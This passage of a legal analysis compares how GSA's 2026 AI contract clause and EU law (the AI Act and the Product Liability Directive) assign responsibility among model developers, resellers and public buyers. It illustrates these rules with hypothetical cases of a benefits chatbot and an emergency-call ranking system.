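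The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained why its members, firms that sell to the government, objected to the June version too. Most of them integrate or use other companies' models, so they cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer disclose how the model reached an answer. The coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a developer refuses to cooperate.

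Others in the industry wanted the duties assigned differently. BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers and exclude most service providers, which it thought would be unable to comply. FedScoop reported that Nvidia, which develops models, wanted the duties to "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Both proposals suited those who made them, but they also had some logic, since only a developer can retrain its model and a company can't leak agency data it doesn't handle.

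GSA moved towards Nvidia's position. A contractor must now pass the clause's duties to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the model. This rule works well for data protection but badly for faults in the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, developers cannot access the accounts where their models run. A developer that sells only through Bedrock may therefore handle no government data and have no duties under the clause, even though only that developer can correct the weights.

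The contractor keeps its own responsibilities under the clause. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises integrators that they may have to meet the requirements even when they do not control the model, and that they may depend on its provider for the information they must disclose. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and may rely on their signed statements and existing security certifications as evidence. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. This gives a reseller some reason not to ask about violations, though its duty to vet suppliers gives it a reason to ask.

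The clause also overrides the contractor's commercial terms, so a developer's licence cannot cancel what a reseller owes the agency. But the licence still governs what the developer owes the reseller, which may be very little. Large contractors can perhaps persuade a developer to sign matching terms, while a small reseller probably has to accept the standard licence and remain liable to the agency for anything the licence doesn't cover. Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting to the override.

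Open-weight models widen the gap because their developers may have no contract with anyone in the chain. The June draft required contractors to pass terms down to these developers, which PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, called unworkable. The final clause lets contractors skip the terms on foreign origin and control, but only for models whose weights, code and training data are all public. In practice, an integrator that downloads an open-weight model will be solely responsible for it.

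### Tests, incidents and updates

The March draft gave the government the right to test a system at any time, as its staff used it and with its own benchmarks. The contractor had to supply the interfaces for automated testing. The draft did not require the agency to test, and it did not relieve the contractor of responsibility if the model passed. The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments of truthfulness, bias and safety, and lets it suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

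The March text allowed the agency to keep its benchmarks secret and did not require it to share the results. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the questions, but a reseller that learns only that its model failed 60 of 1,000 questions can do little with that information. The agency could release 20 of the 60 failures, which would give the developer something to investigate while keeping most of the test usable.

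Developers cannot see what agency staff ask. The March draft limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary and required contractors to log each access. It also required them to check the system's outputs regularly against verified facts, but excluded the answers the government received from those checks. A developer would therefore have measured the error rate on its own questions, and the rate on the agency's questions might have been different.

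The agency also gets some record of how a system reached an answer. Under the March draft, a system that reasoned in steps, searched documents or acted as an agent had to provide a summary of those steps, its reasons for sending a request to one model over another, and links to its sources. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause still requires a summary of the steps that the system records. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so an agency might see that a chatbot searched the right rulebook but not why it misread the page.

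The contractor must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it is over, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. The June draft could have required reports about any incident at any supplier, but the final clause covers only those that affect a model used in the contract and may compromise government data. The rule would apply if a hacker copied the prompts that FDA staff had typed into Elsa, but not to the guidance documents Elsa invented, because that was not a security incident.

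If any rules cover faults of that kind, they are the rules on model changes. The contractor must give 30 days' notice before a material change such as replacing the model. If the model's provider decides to retire a version, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the provider's announcement and use best efforts to provide access to the replacement. A reseller can manage both rules, since the second deadline starts only when the provider announces the retirement.

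A third deadline, which is harder to meet, gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that materially worsens the model's truthfulness, performance, bias or safeguards. A reseller can meet it only if the developer tells it that the new version is worse or if it tests the new version itself. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified such a change, so a contractor that never tested its product might never have had to report one.

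### Refusals, custom work and removal

The March draft barred a model from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". It also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", wording close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. But GSA added that contractors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights.

Under that exception, a developer that blocked requests with a separate filter would have had to turn the filter off, while one that trained the same refusal into the weights could have left the refusal in place. This would have given developers a reason to put their limits in the weights, which agencies find hardest to inspect. A reseller might have been unable to comply if the developer ran the filter on its own computers.

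GSA removed the ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and PSC welcomed the narrower licence. The final clause now requires notice when a change materially weakens a model's safeguards. A new version that refuses more requests would seem to require notice only if the refusals count as worse performance.

The clause settles who owns custom work, which federal purchasing rules leave open. The government owns "custom developments" made for it under the contract, and the contractor keeps the underlying model. In the March text, custom developments included fine-tuned models. The coalition had feared that the government would also acquire contractors' existing material whenever a model's answer drew on it. Under the final clause, the government does not acquire ownership of products and know-how that contractors already had.

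Owning a fine-tuned model may not make an agency much less dependent on the developer, because the agency could have no right to run it without the developer's base model. At the end of the contract, the contractor must delete the fine-tuned weights, indexes and backups unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If someone sues over the model's advice two years later, the version that gave the advice may be gone. The final clause drops logs and metadata from the outputs that the government owns, so an agency that wants a record of which version answered which question should ask for one in its order.

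If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor would owe the cost of taking the model out of service, up to $500,000 on a $2 million order. That payment would not cover harm the model has already done. The cap protects a reseller from paying several times what it earned on a small order.

### The budget office's instructions

GSA based the March draft on memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. The memorandum directs agencies to write AI contracts that protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and let officials keep testing what they have bought. The coalition cited the memorandum against GSA because it also directs agencies to give vendors clear and specific requirements, and the coalition thought the clause's scope was neither clear nor specific.

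Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order also requires contracts to make vendors pay removal costs if they break these terms and do not fix the problem, and GSA's provision comes from this requirement. The March draft required models not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

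FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), made these principles a main objection in a joint letter. GSA replaced most of the wording with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, said "Hallelujah" and thought the change showed how unworkable the original was. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries called the final text a significant improvement but warned that an administration could still interpret it to suit its politics. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, objected that the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", which nobody has defined.

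The softer duty also suits resellers better. They can configure a chatbot but cannot train the model, so they could hardly have promised neutrality on the developer's behalf.

Memorandum M-25-21, also from April 2025, places duties on the agency itself. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and assess its likely effects. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, ensure that a person can intervene, and give people a way to appeal. The agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer waives them in that particular case.

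An agency cannot meet these duties by buying from a careful contractor. The March draft required contractors to give the agency, on request, existing documentation for its impact assessment. But only the agency knows which questions its public asks, and limits on access to government data keep most other people from reading the answers.

### A benefits chatbot after an update

A federal agency that pays disability benefits orders a $2 million chatbot from a reseller on GSA's schedule. The reseller connects a developer's model, running in a commercial cloud, to the agency's rulebook. Recipients lose their benefit in any month they earn more than $1,600, or $2,700 if they are blind. The chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day, 400 of them about earnings, and gets 1% of those 400 wrong.

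Then the developer replaces the model, and the new version gets 10% wrong, mostly because it quotes the higher limit to people who are not blind. A sighted woman asks how much she can earn, is given the higher limit, and takes a job at $2,000 a month. Three months later the agency demands that she repay $4,500, three months of her benefit.

The agency has the best chance of noticing. If the developer had announced on 1 March that it would retire the old version on 31 March, the reseller would have had five business days to tell the agency, which would then have had about three weeks to test the replacement. On 100 earnings questions, the old version would have given about one wrong answer and the new one about ten. If the developer changed the model without announcing it and kept the same name, the reseller might not know either. Finding the fault by reading random conversations would then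 be slow, since only 40 in 20,000 are wrong. Staff who read 50 a day would need about a week for an even chance of seeing a wrong one, and they would have to recognise it.

The agency had to test the chatbot only if it counts as high-impact. The agency could argue that it does not, because officials decide who gets benefits and the chatbot only explains the rules. That argument is weak because people consult the chatbot before they take a job. If the agency accepted the argument, M-25-21 would not require it to monitor the chatbot closely, and the error might continue until recipients complained about the demands for money.

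Nobody attacked the system, so the 72-hour incident rule does not apply. If the reseller learns that the new version is worse, it must give notice within seven days. The developer may have to give notice only if its contract with the reseller requires it. The clause leaves it to the agency to warn the public. In 30 days the chatbot would have given about 1,200 wrong answers on earnings. To find them, staff would have to read all 12,000 conversations on the subject, which would take 400 hours at two minutes each.

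The agency's quickest remedy is to suspend the chatbot, which it may do at any time. The reseller can also fix the chatbot without changing the model's weights, by having ordinary software insert the correct limit from a table. Only the developer can improve the model or restore the old version, and the reseller may have no right to demand either.

The woman will probably bear the first loss. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of a disability pension because he had relied on a federal employee's outdated advice about earnings. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. The woman could not easily sue for damages either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on misrepresentation, including careless misrepresentation. Her best hope would be a waiver, since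 some benefit laws let an agency forgive repayment by people who were not at fault. A private company would have less legal protection than the agency. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares.

She could try suing the reseller or the developer under state law, but courts are reluctant to make a company pay for purely financial losses when it had no dealings with the injured person. If the agency had specified the chatbot closely, the companies might also raise the Boyle defense, though no official chose or approved the wrong limit.

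The agency's claim against the reseller is not much stronger. The commercial purchasing clause excludes consequential damages, which would normally include the 400 hours of staff time. A reseller that chose a well-regarded model and configured it sensibly has probably made reasonable efforts at accuracy, so the agency may be unable to end the contract for cause and collect removal costs. If the agency's order had allowed at most 2% wrong answers on earnings, a rate of 10% would be a clear breach, and the agency could demand a repair or a lower price. The reseller would then have to pay for the repair unless the developer had promised it the same 2% limit.

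## European law: responsibility follows control and modification

In the United States, contracts and court decisions largely determine what a developer owes after handover, while the European Union sets out more of this in legislation. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, and transfers some of those duties to anyone who substantially changes a system. Its Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. Under both laws, government testing does little to reduce the maker's responsibility. But the AI Act's most relevant duties do not apply until December 2027, and the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

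### Duties that continue after the sale

Under the AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is any organisation, including a public authority, that uses a system in its work. When an integrator builds a product on a developer's model, the integrator is normally the provider of the system, and the developer is the provider of the model.

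The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others perform tasks that the Act lists, such as deciding who receives public benefits or ranking emergency calls. Michigan's MiDAS performed one of the listed tasks, but the Act might not have covered it, because the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

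Suppose an integrator builds a system on a developer's language model to rank emergency calls by urgency, and a regional ambulance service buys it. Once the high-risk rules apply, *Article 72*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the integrator to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The article does not give the integrator access to the ambulance service's network, so much of the data has to come from the service.

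The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the service's matching duties. The service must follow the integrator's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the service has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the integrator and the national regulator. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the system in an EU database and may not use a system that the provider has not registered.

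Suppose that on 3 March the service learns that the system ranked a cardiac arrest as non-urgent and the caller died. It must tell the integrator immediately, and then the regulator. The integrator must report the death as soon as it suspects a link to the system, and no later than 13 March. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the limit is 10 days for a death, 15 days for most other serious incidents, and two days for the most widespread ones or for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The integrator must also investigate and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

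These rules are broader than the reporting rule in GSA's clause, which covers only security incidents. In Europe, a wrong ranking that leads to a death is reportable even if nobody attacked the system. An invented citation in a letter would be reportable only if it led to serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights.

The deployer's duty to report and the provider's monitoring both exclude police forces' sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police system may know almost as little about its errors as Anthropic knew about Claude's errors on classified networks.

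### How a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.

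If the ambulance service bought the system only to summarise calls and its own staff later set it to rank them, the service would become the provider. It would have to assess the system against the Act's requirements, document it, monitor it and report incidents. The integrator would no longer be the provider of that system.

Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the integrator, as the original provider, would still have to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Boyle also calls for disclosing known dangers, but only as a condition of the supplier's defense.

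However, the original provider does not owe this help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exception makes some sense, because a company can hardly prepare documentation for uses it has ruled out. But such a statement is easy to add to a standard licence, and cautious companies will probably all include one. The ambulance service would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

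Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model inside it, specifying the information and technical access the provider will get. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. This requirement seems hard to apply to open-weight models, which a provider can download without dealing with the developer. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities, so an ambulance service that neglected a provider's duties might not be fined.

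### The one-third rule for models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting their models for the companies that build on them. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, somebody who modifies such a model usually takes on these duties if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 calculations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 10^25. The integrator fine-tunes the model on recorded emergency calls, using 100 chips for 10 days. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 calculations a second, the fine-tuning takes about 4.3 × 10^22 calculations, or 0.14% of the original. The integrator would have to run those chips for more than six years to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that modifiers will become providers only in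 exceptional cases.

The result may be different if the integrator cannot find out or estimate the original figure. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 for models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for the rest. The same 10-day job on a smaller model would therefore make the integrator a provider. Its duties would cover only its own modification, but a modifier that exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

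The rule is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Researchers have removed models' refusals with so little fine-tuning that doing so would not make anyone the provider of the altered model. But the integrator would still be the provider of the emergency-call system, because Article 25 depends on what the change does to the system rather than how much computation it took.

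### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025, with bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images added on 2 December 2026 |
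| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list, such as those for benefits or emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. Articles 72 and 73 are not, but they have no practical effect yet. The Commission explained to national governments, in a presentation on the proposal (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the article defining high-risk systems applies, so nobody has duties that depend on that label.

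If the ambulance service bought its system today, only the model developer's duties, of those described above, would already apply. A system already on the market in December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A service that bought a system in November 2027 and never changed it could therefore use it for almost three years before the rules applied. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, which gives suppliers and agencies a reason to keep an old version even when a new one makes fewer mistakes.

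### Military and national security uses

The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not cover AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies whether a ministry or a contractor runs the system. If a European defence ministry ran Claude as the Pentagon did, Articles 25, 26, 72 and 73 would not apply, and the contract would again determine most of the developer's obligations.

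The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A police force that used the same analysis tool as an intelligence service would have to comply, because ordinary policing is a matter of public security rather than national security. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, notes that the two are difficult to distinguish in practice. The exemption also refers to AI systems rather than models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties even if one of its customers is an army.

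### Who can claim for a defective product

An injured person can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, but not under the AI Act. The directive treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

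Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies or agencies. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property, unless they use the property only for work. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they use the data for work at all. They cannot claim for financial loss alone. The caller's family could therefore sue over the cardiac arrest, but the woman the benefits chatbot misled about her earnings could not have used the directive to recover the $4,500. Nor could most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue for negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

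The family could sue the integrator as maker of the whole system, the developer as maker of a defective component, or both, and each would be liable for the full amount. The developer would not be liable if the fault came from the integrator's design, for example an instruction to treat calls from people who sound calm as less urgent.

The defect would be difficult to prove, but the directive helps. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if they refuse. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The delay to the AI Act therefore weakens some injury claims, because companies cannot break high-risk rules that do not yet apply. The ambulance service may also hold the logs, and the family might need other national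 rules to get them because the service would not normally be a defendant under the directive.

It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone-Verlag, a reader had a toxic reaction after following a printed health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. A developer would probably argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also only information. That argument seems weaker for a system that ranks emergency calls, since a wrong ranking itself delays the ambulance.

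### Faults after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from something still within its control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive counts a product as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else.

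A developer that cannot see or alter its model on a closed network may still be able to send a new version, as Anthropic could with Claude Gov. If the developer learned from other customers that its model misjudges callers who speak quietly and did nothing, it would probably be liable for a death that a corrected version would have prevented. If it supplied the corrected version but the ambulance service did not install it, the developer would have a good defence, because the recitals treat installation by the owner as beyond the manufacturer's control.

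Responsibility can also move to a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it, because that company becomes the product's manufacturer. A substantial update also counts as putting a new product on the market, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. So if a model went on sale in November 2026 under the 1985 rules, a substantially different version released in 2027 would fall under the new ones. It is uncertain whether an ambulance service that retrained its own copy of a model would become a manufacturer, since the directive's definitions refer to commercial activity.

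Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, its old law will still govern claims against companies, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. They may be able to sue the state for the delay.

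### Model clauses for public buyers

Public buyers can also write AI duties into their contracts. A Commission-supported network of public buyers published template clauses in 2023, based on terms the city of Amsterdam had developed, and updated them in March 2025 to match the final AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep it accurate and secure, correct faults, and let the buyer audit its compliance. A lighter version covers other systems.

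The clauses are voluntary. An ambulance service that used the full version today would have a contractual right to much of what the Act will require in a year. But the clauses do not cover acceptance, liability or intellectual property, so the buyer has to settle these in the main contract. If the system misranked calls, the clauses would give the service a right to a repair but would not determine what the integrator owed for the consequences.

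Contract terms also bind only the supplier that signs them. A reseller bound by GSA's clause may have no power over the model's developer, and a European integrator could have the same problem. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on models, may publish voluntary terms for contracts between integrators and their suppliers, which could help.

### Whether the buyer's tests protect the maker

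Even if the ambulance service tested the system on 600 recorded calls that needed an ambulance at once and it ranked all of them correctly, the system could still have a rare fault, as in the example of the 1,000 clean prompts.

The service's test, even if careless, would not reduce what the integrator or developer owed the caller's family, because under the directive a court may not reduce a manufacturer's liability on the ground that somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A contract cannot limit the family's claim either. The nearest equivalent to the Boyle defense protects a manufacturer only when the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A law that dictated how to rank calls might provide that defense, but a specification in a purchase contract would not.

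The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault when the system went on sale. The directive allows this defence unless a member state excludes it, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge available at the time, and one buyer's 600 calls are weak evidence of what that knowledge could have revealed. If the service had found the fault, the test would count against the developer by showing that a maker could have found it too.

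Testing matters more between the service and the integrator, because their contract and national law govern that relationship. In Germany, for example, a buyer who knew of a defect when it signed the contract generally cannot claim for it afterwards. A service that saw the system miss three calls in testing and bought it anyway might have to bear its own losses. After paying the family, the integrator might also try to recover part of the money from the service.
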